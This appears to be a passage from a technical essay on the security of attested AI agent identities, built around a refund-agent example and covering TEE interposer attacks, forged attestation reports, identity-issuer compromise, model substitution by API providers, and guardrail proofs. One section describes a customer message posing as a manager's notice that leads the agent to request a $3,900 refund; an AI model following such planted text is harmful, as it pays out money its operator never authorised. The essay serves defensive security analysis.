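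**Restarts and old state.** The host can stop and restart the virtual machine at any time, which erases anything the agent held only in memory. Encrypted files on disk survive a restart, but the host can replace them with older copies. Suppose the agent's code allows $20,000 in refunds a day and keeps the running total in an encrypted file. The host can't edit the total, but it can copy the file in the morning, wait until the agent reaches its limit, and restore the copy. The old file decrypts correctly and shows a total of zero.

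The host can start the same image several times. Each copy is a genuine instance of version 4.2.1, with its own key and valid evidence. If each copy keeps its own total, the $20,000 limit applies to each one separately.

| What the host does | What the agent's code allows in a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | $20,000 |
| Restores the morning's file three times | $80,000 |
| Starts five copies, each with its own file | $100,000 |
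| Starts five copies and restores each file three times | $400,000 |

The simplest remedy is for the payments API itself to keep the total for the registered deployment. The limit is then $20,000 in every row.

A machine can also detect old files with a hardware counter that only goes up. The agent stores the counter's value in each file and rejects any file whose value is lower than the current count. But an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat the counter. *Hello Again* (2026) reports weaknesses in how Intel and AMD systems use flash memory chips with such counters to detect old state. On the AMD systems, the attack works even if the flash chip has no vulnerability. The tests targeted Windows login PINs on a laptop mainboard, so they don't show that the same attack works on a cloud server.

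### Physical possession

Since September 2025, researchers have published three TEE attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Two, WireTap and TEE.fail, read the encrypted traffic between the processor and memory. The third, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location.

*TEE Anchor* traces these attacks largely to the choice of deterministic encryption for the processor, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat at an address knows that the data was the same both times, and such repetitions can reveal a key while the processor is using it. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided the repetitions but, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted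 the repetitions on servers because it wanted to encrypt up to a terabyte.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel products affected | SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access | Direct access to the server's memory | Direct access to the server's memory | Direct access to the server's memory |
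| Equipment | Under $1,000 | $50 to $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | Not given | About 15 minutes |
| Attestation key | Recovered | Within reach, according to Intel | Recovered the key that certifies attestation keys |

The cost range for Battering RAM comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, which gives a single range for that attack and WireTap. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. Chuang and colleagues say they built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment, which people often dismissed as confined to laboratories before these attacks.

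With the key from a fully updated Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for software that ran without any protection. According to the Ritual article, one forged TDX report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements. Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA graphics processor's attestation from a different computer as their own, so they could pass NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads outside any TEE.

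On AMD's Zen 5 servers, Chuang and colleagues recovered an application's signing key from a confidential virtual machine. This is different from recovering AMD's attestation key, but losing its own signing key would be almost as bad for the refund agent, because a thief could sign refund requests for as long as the agent's credentials remained valid. The signing code was already constant-time, so following AMD's usual advice to developers would not have prevented the theft.

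Intel and AMD regard these attacks as outside what their products promise. After the first two, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, and it kept to this position for the third in its *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel does say that an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory addresses. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

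AMD's notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) concerns a report that someone with physical access might run code on the Secure Processor. AMD called this attack out of scope too, but had already released firmware against it when it published the notice in August 2026. Firmware can't fix the memory encryption, which is built into the processor. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change it, so affected servers will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

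How much this matters depends on who can reach the machine. At a large cloud provider, an outsider would have to get past guards and access controls, and an insider would have to install the equipment on a live system and retrieve the data without colleagues noticing. But if the refund agent's operator keeps the server in its own office, the party with physical access is the same one whose honesty the payments company wanted the TEE to check. One false refund at the $4,000 limit would pay for the equipment four times over.

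### Why one leaked key is enough

A verifier can judge the refund agent's machine only from a signature, a certificate from the chip's maker and a list of measurements. It accepts the measurements because a genuine chip signs only what it has measured. A thief who has the chip's key can sign false measurements, and the signature and certificate will look as valid as before.

Suppose the thief writes a report on an ordinary laptop. They copy the measurements for version 4.2.1, add the verifier's new nonce and the digest of a public key they generated, and sign it all with the stolen key. The nonce is fresh, the measurements match, and the thief can prove possession of the new key. Protections against replay and relay don't stop this forgery, because the thief isn't reusing anyone's evidence.

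If a verifier accepts 5,000 servers, a thief who takes the key from one of them can produce false evidence for any program from anywhere, however well the other servers are protected. The evidence will carry that one server's identity, but nothing in it shows that the key has leaked. The key keeps working until the maker revokes the certificate or the verifier stops accepting that server, and somebody has to discover the theft before either can happen.

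An outsider with only a stolen chip key can't pass as the live refund agent, because the proof also requires the name from `shop.example`. A dishonest operator can, because it issues that name itself, and so can an intruder with root on one of the agent's machines.

### The issuer, the verifier and the build system

An attacker who controls SPIRE's server can sign any name in the trust domain. In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)*, Cappos and colleagues ranked this danger against others. Each participant scored attacks for impact and likelihood, and the group multiplied the median scores. They studied SPIRE 0.6.1, an early version, and Vega dates their analysis to 2018.

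Nine of the ten highest-scoring attacks followed from the architecture and required no software flaw. The other overloaded the server with requests, which rate limiting mitigates. In the top four, a malicious server either stole identities or issued false ones.

Cappos and colleagues explain that the server has the root signing key, and that hiding it better would help little because an attacker who controls the server can ask it for signatures. They considered splitting the signing among several parties but decided the added complexity wasn't worth it. The scores are the judgement of a few people who knew the code, so their exact order means little, but any system with one signing authority has this weakness.

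Vega warns that someone who controls the server's database can register their own workloads, or add their own keys to the bundle that other parties use to check names. The attacker may not need to break into the server itself to do this. If the server gets its authority from a higher certificate authority, an attacker who takes over that higher authority controls the whole trust domain. Vega's remedy is to use several small trust domains with different authorities above them, so that compromising one doesn't compromise the rest.

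A dishonest verifier can state that any program is version 4.2.1. MITRE counts verification services run by cloud providers and chip makers as part of this threat, since somebody might break into such a service or force its operator to cooperate. A relying party can avoid this threat by accepting only chip-signed evidence and checking it itself. The payments company would then have to protect its own verifier and keep its own reference values.

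A service that checks the chip's signature directly still has to trust the chip's maker. The Ritual article suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could order them to hand over keys in secret, though it describes this argument as speculative. A shop that wants a higher refund limit can't order a chip maker to hand over keys, so this risk matters more for services that hold data a government wants.

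An attacker in the build system can put altered code into the release that everyone approves as 4.2.1. The digest, the chip's report and the verifier's result will then all be correct, even though the refund agent now has no spending limit. Hardware can't detect this, but an independent rebuild from the reviewed source can, unless the attacker has also altered the source or the tools that both builds use.

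Forgery is harder if different organisations control the issuer and the verifier. The operator's issuer can sign a false name but can't make a chip report false measurements. The payments company's verifier can approve the wrong code but can't sign a name for `shop.example`. If the API requires both a signed name and the verifier's approval, an attacker outside the two companies has to break into both systems.

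### Limiting the damage

Short credential lifetimes help once the intruder has lost access to the machine. Suppose an intruder gets root at 14:00 and the company removes them at 17:00. If they copied a newly issued one-hour credential and its key at 16:59, they can use it until 17:59. A ten-minute credential would expire at 17:09. Neither lifetime helps during the three hours when the intruder has root. MITRE suggests renewing credentials only while the machine passes attestation, which shortens that period if the attestation detects the intrusion.

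**Confining each identity to a few machines** limits how many names the intruder gets, as in the example with 40 machines. But the company then can't move the refund agent to a machine that has no entry for it.

**Hardware-held keys** stop the intruder from taking the key, so the intruder can get signatures from the chip only until 17:00. Before then, however, an intruder with root can have the chip sign requests dated 17:30 or 18:00 and save them for later. The payments API can block these saved requests by issuing a random challenge and accepting only signed requests that include it, because the intruder can't know the challenge in advance.

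**Location checks** address physical attacks by showing that a processor is in a building where outsiders can't reach it. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE services have started using these checks since their disclosure, and that others are adding a stricter check that accepts only individually listed processors. These services would reject a key from a server in someone's basement, because its processor isn't on the list.

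Cloud providers differ in how much they certify. According to the Ritual article, AWS signs all Nitro attestation documents, and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines have a certificate showing that they run in Azure. Google's confidential virtual machines had no equivalent when the article appeared, although its Confidential Space service issues signed tokens. Google publishes the firmware for its virtual machines, so someone could run that firmware on their own Intel server and get evidence that looks the same as evidence from Google's data centre.

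Intel has published a standard way for a server's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools weren't available when the article appeared. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines through a scheme that covers TEEs from different makers. These statements are only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs them, and they don't prevent an attack by an insider at an approved site.

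**Revocation** depends on what was compromised. If the firmware has a flaw, the verifier can raise the minimum version it accepts. If an attacker steals an attestation key, the verifier has to reject that processor until the owner can give it a new identity. On Intel's servers, a factory reset creates a new platform identifier, which invalidates earlier ownership statements. If a Milan chip's seed leaks, the verifier should stop accepting the chip, because the keys for all firmware versions derive from that seed and an update doesn't replace it.

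The table assumes that the payments company checks both the agent's name and its code.

| What the attacker controls | What they can forge | What they cannot forge | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another program under the same account | Requests signed with any key it can read or use | Facts that the kernel records about other processes | The kernel keeps programs apart |
| Root where the agent runs | Any identity that the server allows on that machine, and the agent's digest if root takes over before it starts | Identities scheduled elsewhere, and digests already in a TPM | The server ties each identity to the right machines |
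| Hypervisor, no TEE | Everything that root can, and quotes from a virtual TPM that it runs | Identities scheduled on machines it doesn't control | The cloud operator is honest |
| Hypervisor, with a TEE | Inputs, the time, old state and extra copies | The agent's signature, or a report that altered code is 4.2.1 | The chip and its firmware have no usable flaw, and the measurements cover what the host supplies |
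| The hardware itself | Evidence for any software, once they have extracted the attestation key | Evidence under another chip's identity | Nobody untrusted can reach the machine |
| The identity issuer | Any name in its trust domain | A chip's report | The server, its database and any higher authority are secure |
| The verifier | A passing result for any program | A name from the operator's issuer | The verifier is honest and secure |
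| The build system | An altered release that everyone accepts as 4.2.1 | A digest that matches an independent rebuild of the reviewed source | Somebody rebuilds the release and compares |

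## What an attested identity does not say about conduct

Suppose that no attacker has touched the host, the chip or the verifier, and every check passes. The payments company then knows that version 4.2.1 of the live refund agent signed a request for a 40-dollar refund. It still has to decide whether to pay. Getting from the agent's identity to a safe request takes several premises:

1. Version 4.2.1 of the live refund agent signed this request.
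2. Version 4.2.1 has no fault that affects this request.
3. The agent judges this claim as well as it judged the claims in its reviewers' tests.
4. Nothing that the agent read has turned it against the operator's instructions.
5. The language model behind the agent is the one that the reviewers tested.
6. Therefore the request is safe to serve.

Platform identity and attestation support the first premise but provide no evidence for the second through fifth, any of which can be false while the first is true.

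### Faults and chance

Reviewers sometimes approve code that has bugs. Suppose version 4.2.1 of a refund agent checks the warehouse's record before refunding an item, but treats a blank record as "returned". A customer who keeps a kettle may then get a 40-dollar refund anyway. The agent's digest still matches the approved one, because the approved file contains the bug.

That bug produces the same mistake whenever the record is blank, so a test can find it. The model's output is less consistent, because software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

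Suppose the agent wrongly approves one claim in 1,000. A reviewer who tries 500 claims will see no error with probability

0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.61.

After 500 tests without an error, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. At 1,000 claims a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean six wrong refunds daily. The calculation assumes that real claims resemble the test claims, but people trying to cheat the agent will look for claims that differ from those tested.

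### Text that redirects an attested agent

A customer reports a cracked kettle and adds a line that looks like an internal notice, saying a manager has approved a refund of $3,900. If the model follows that line, it calls for the refund, and the agent program builds the request and signs it with the attested key. The amount is below the $4,000 limit. The message does not change the image digest, the manifest value or the chip's report.

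Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering, and write that a TEE cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from hijacked reasoning. As a direction for research, they suggest feeding signs of unusual behaviour into credential checks so that a hijacked agent loses its access. Measuring the customer's message wouldn't help, because nobody has a list of approved messages to compare it with.

Attestation is more useful for rules that the code enforces. Suppose the code in version 4.2.1 refuses any refund above the order's price and sends money only to the card that paid. The 3,900-dollar call then fails, whatever the model outputs. The payments company can conclude that the request obeys the limits in the reviewed code, but not that it is safe, because a dishonest customer could still keep an undamaged kettle and get 40 dollars back.

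### A hosted model that changes under the same name

The refund agent's manifest identifies its model only by name, so the company that hosts the model can retrain it, compress it or give it new hidden instructions without changing the agent's evidence.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from 10 providers, over more than four months, and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. They also asked for the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody changes the model, so the researchers compared averages over two adjacent periods of 24 samples:

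*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

If one token's mean moves from −0.2 to −1.6 and another's from −3.0 to −1.8, *S* is (1.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.3. Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The paper reports 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 endpoints from OpenAI. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, where a customer might expect the most stability. Nobody confirmed any of the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

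The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the hardware or software that runs it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the choice of graphics processor, compiler optimisations and misrouted requests among other possible causes of changed outputs. An alarm therefore gives the payments company a reason to test the refund agent again, but it is weak evidence that the provider cheated. The method also needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them on request.

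Text alone reveals less about which model produced it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name is unreliable because a provider can instruct it to give another. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Monitoring with a fixed set of prompts, as in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), has the same weakness if the provider learns the prompts.

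A test from October 2026 does better with text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, consider a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They run the advertised model themselves and calculate how surprising each response is under it:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A response has a *z* of 3.6 if its surprise is 42 and the model's own text would average 24 with a standard deviation of 5. The test first adjusts for the randomness setting that the provider seems to use, then counts the responses with *z* above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than honest providers' usual settings would explain.

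| Test with 200 requests | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 endpoints treated as honest | False alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any endpoint |
| 10% of responses from another model, 16 combinations | Detected at least 69% of the time in 13 of them |
| Previous release of the same model, from its developer's platform, long responses | Detected at most 7% of the time, even with 25% of responses replaced |

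Mei and colleagues constructed the substitutions by mixing responses and did not detect a real provider substituting a model. The last row matters most for the refund agent, because a neighbouring release is a likely replacement for its model. Running the test also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. If the payments company ran it every day on the endpoint with the 6.9% rate, it would get about 25 false alarms a year.

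### What a cooperating provider could prove

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the provider add a signed field to its responses, tying a hash of the request to a hash of the response. When a response arrives in pieces, the signature covers a chain of hashes, so a missing or reordered piece is detectable. Intermediaries that rewrite a request can add signed receipts for their changes.

With such a signature, the payments company could check that the provider returned a call for a 40-dollar refund and that the agent's host didn't invent it. The signature would also help against unofficial resellers. Guan cites an audit of 17 resellers that appeared in 187 research papers. In that audit, 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. But Guan says the signature does not prove which weights the provider used, that there was no hidden prompt, or that the answer is true.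 A provider that swaps the model can still sign the new model's responses. Guan tested a prototype on a simulated gateway and provider, not on a commercial service.

An inference provider could attest to a model's weights by running the model in a TEE with a protected graphics processor, as Omega does, and including the weights' digest in the evidence. Customers could then compare digests to see whether the weights had changed, while the provider kept the weights themselves secret. Grigor and colleagues estimate that a TEE makes local computation up to 1.3 times slower, but say that large API services would have to change their serving systems to offer such proofs.

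| Method | What it can show | What the provider must do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Outputs have changed, or don't fit the advertised model | Return log probabilities, or use a model with published weights | The cause, and changes too small to detect |
| Signed response | The signer returned this answer to this request | Sign each response | The weights and any hidden prompt |
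| Attested inference | The service loaded weights with this digest | Run the model in a TEE and publish evidence | Whether this model makes good decisions |

### Proof-of-Guardrail

An operator may want to keep its agent private but still prove that a safety check ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system built for this. The check is a *guardrail*, a program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses.

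1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program into an AWS Nitro enclave, which measures both.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent afterwards, so the measurement does not cover the agent.
3. The agent can reach its language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail.
4. The enclave signs a document with its measurement and a hash of the response and, in the general design, the user's input.
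5. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, then checks the hash.

Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, using one guardrail for harmful content and another that checks facts through web searches. The user's check took 5 milliseconds. The other average times were:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s |
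| Response to those messages | 2.05 s | 2.83 s |
| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s |
| Response to factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s |
| Creating the attestation | Not applicable | 0.10 s |

The enclave made these steps 25% to 38% slower, although individual times varied so much that the exact percentages mean little. The enclave's machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a small server that could run OpenClaw. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response.

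Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as "proof of safety". The harmful-content guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their test, so a valid proof could accompany a response to any of the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the private agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent may bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which can't run as code.

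Their implementation has two further gaps. The enclave contains the code that calls the harmful-content model, but the model runs behind an outside API, so the user still has to trust a hosted model. When the agent produces an attestation through its chat tool, the signed data omits the user's question, so a proof for the response "Yes, that is safe" would be valid whatever the user had asked.

The design suits a refund agent better than a chatbot. The payments company could require a public wrapper that compares each refund with the order's price, while the operator keeps its prompts private. Comparing two numbers is less error-prone than classifying harmful content, but the wrapper still needs a trustworthy source for the price.

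### VET: proofs that don't rely on the host

Grigor and colleagues published VET in December 2025 for cases where the host may be dishonest. They cite developers who impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain. Under VET, a verifier uses the keys in the Agent Identity Document to check a proof for each component's output, and checks that each step's outputs match the next step's inputs.

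They compared several kinds of proof, with these rough costs:

| Proof | Time compared with no proof | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| TEE that runs the component | 1 to 1.3 times | Models and tools that the operator runs itself |
| TEE that relays messages to an API | About the same | Public data, since the relay sees the plain text |
| Several parties repeat the computation | One full run for each party | Small programs that always give the same result |
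| Cryptographic proof of the computation | 100 to 10,000 times | Very small models |
| Web Proof | 2 to 5 times | API calls that contain secrets |

A *Web Proof* shows that a particular website sent a particular response. The agent's host and an independent notary set up the TLS connection together, so neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The host can later reveal selected parts, such as the model's answer, while hiding its API key. The website doesn't have to change anything.

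With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.80 seconds on average. A Web Proof raised this to 2.46 seconds for the first message and 6.61 seconds for the 32nd, because each request repeats the whole conversation and the notary's work grows with it.

Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which gets market data through a TEE relay and uses Web Proofs for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.80 seconds, compared with 4.20 seconds when the model's decisions also went through a TEE relay. They accepted the extra 1.6 seconds because using the relay for the model would have exposed the agent's prompts and API key to it. That delay is small for an agent that trades periodically, but a shop that handles many refunds at once would notice it.

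VET assumes that the remote API is honest. A Web Proof shows that the provider's server answered a request that named a certain model, but the provider could have run a different one. VET also relies on the notary being honest, and its design does not protect against someone reusing an old proof.

The host can also choose which outputs to disclose. Suppose the model approves a doubtful claim 10% of the time, and the operator runs the refund agent ten times on the same claim. The chance of at least one approval is

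1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

The operator can send the payments company that approval with a genuine proof and discard the refusals. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs authenticate individual outputs and do not prevent this kind of selection.

### Attribution and recall

A defender of attested identity can reply that nobody should expect it to prove good conduct. A car's number plate doesn't show that the driver is careful, but it helps the police find the car after an accident. Similarly, an agent's identity lets the payments company trace a bad refund, withdraw the faulty version and decide what each version may do.

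Suppose the operator discovers that 4.2.1 pays when the warehouse record is blank. The payments company can't recognise the affected refunds from their amounts, because they look like any others. Over the past month, the operator's account made 30,000 refunds:

| Source of the refunds | Number |
|---|---|
| Support staff | 9,000 |
| Earlier versions of the agent | 16,000 |
| Version 4.2.1 | 5,000 |

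If all the operator's deployments shared one static key, the payments company could only hand over the full list of refunds. If it stored the deployment's name and code digest with each refund, it can give the operator that deployment's 5,000 order numbers to compare with warehouse records. If 2% of those refunds are wrong, at 40 dollars each, the loss is 4,000 dollars. An operator with good deployment records could find the same orders without attestation, but attestation gives the payments company a list that doesn't depend on those records.

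It then withdraws 4.2.1. Support staff and other agents can keep working. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard that lets an issuer immediately notify the services that accept its tokens. Such a notice could reduce the delay from waiting for credentials to expire.

The operator fixes the bug in 4.2.2. The payments company's reviewer reads the change, rebuilds the image and approves its digest for the live deployment:

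```
deployment:  spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund/live
owner:       Refunds team, shop.example

code:        sha256:9b1c...e07f (version 4.2.1)
status:      withdrawn, refuse all refunds

code:        sha256:d40a...17be (version 4.2.2)
status:      active, refunds up to 400.00 for 14 days
```

Version 4.2.2 has a temporary 400-dollar limit because it has no record yet. If its refunds prove sound for two weeks, the payments company can restore the 4,000-dollar limit.

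This reply seems right, but a recall begins only after somebody notices the fault, and the money may be gone by then. The payments company still needs spending limits, checks on individual refunds and a contract that specifies who bears a loss. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so even when a log identifies the responsible software, it may be unclear who has to pay.

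Recall also works best when the fault is in the measured code. If customers can redirect the model with a false notice, 4.2.2 probably has the same weakness as 4.2.1. If a change by the model's provider caused the bad refunds, the log will show the same agent digest before and after the change. The operator could spend days looking for a bug in 4.2.1, replace it with 4.2.2 and still get bad refunds. Storing the model's name and any signed response or weight digest with each refund would make that mistake less likely.
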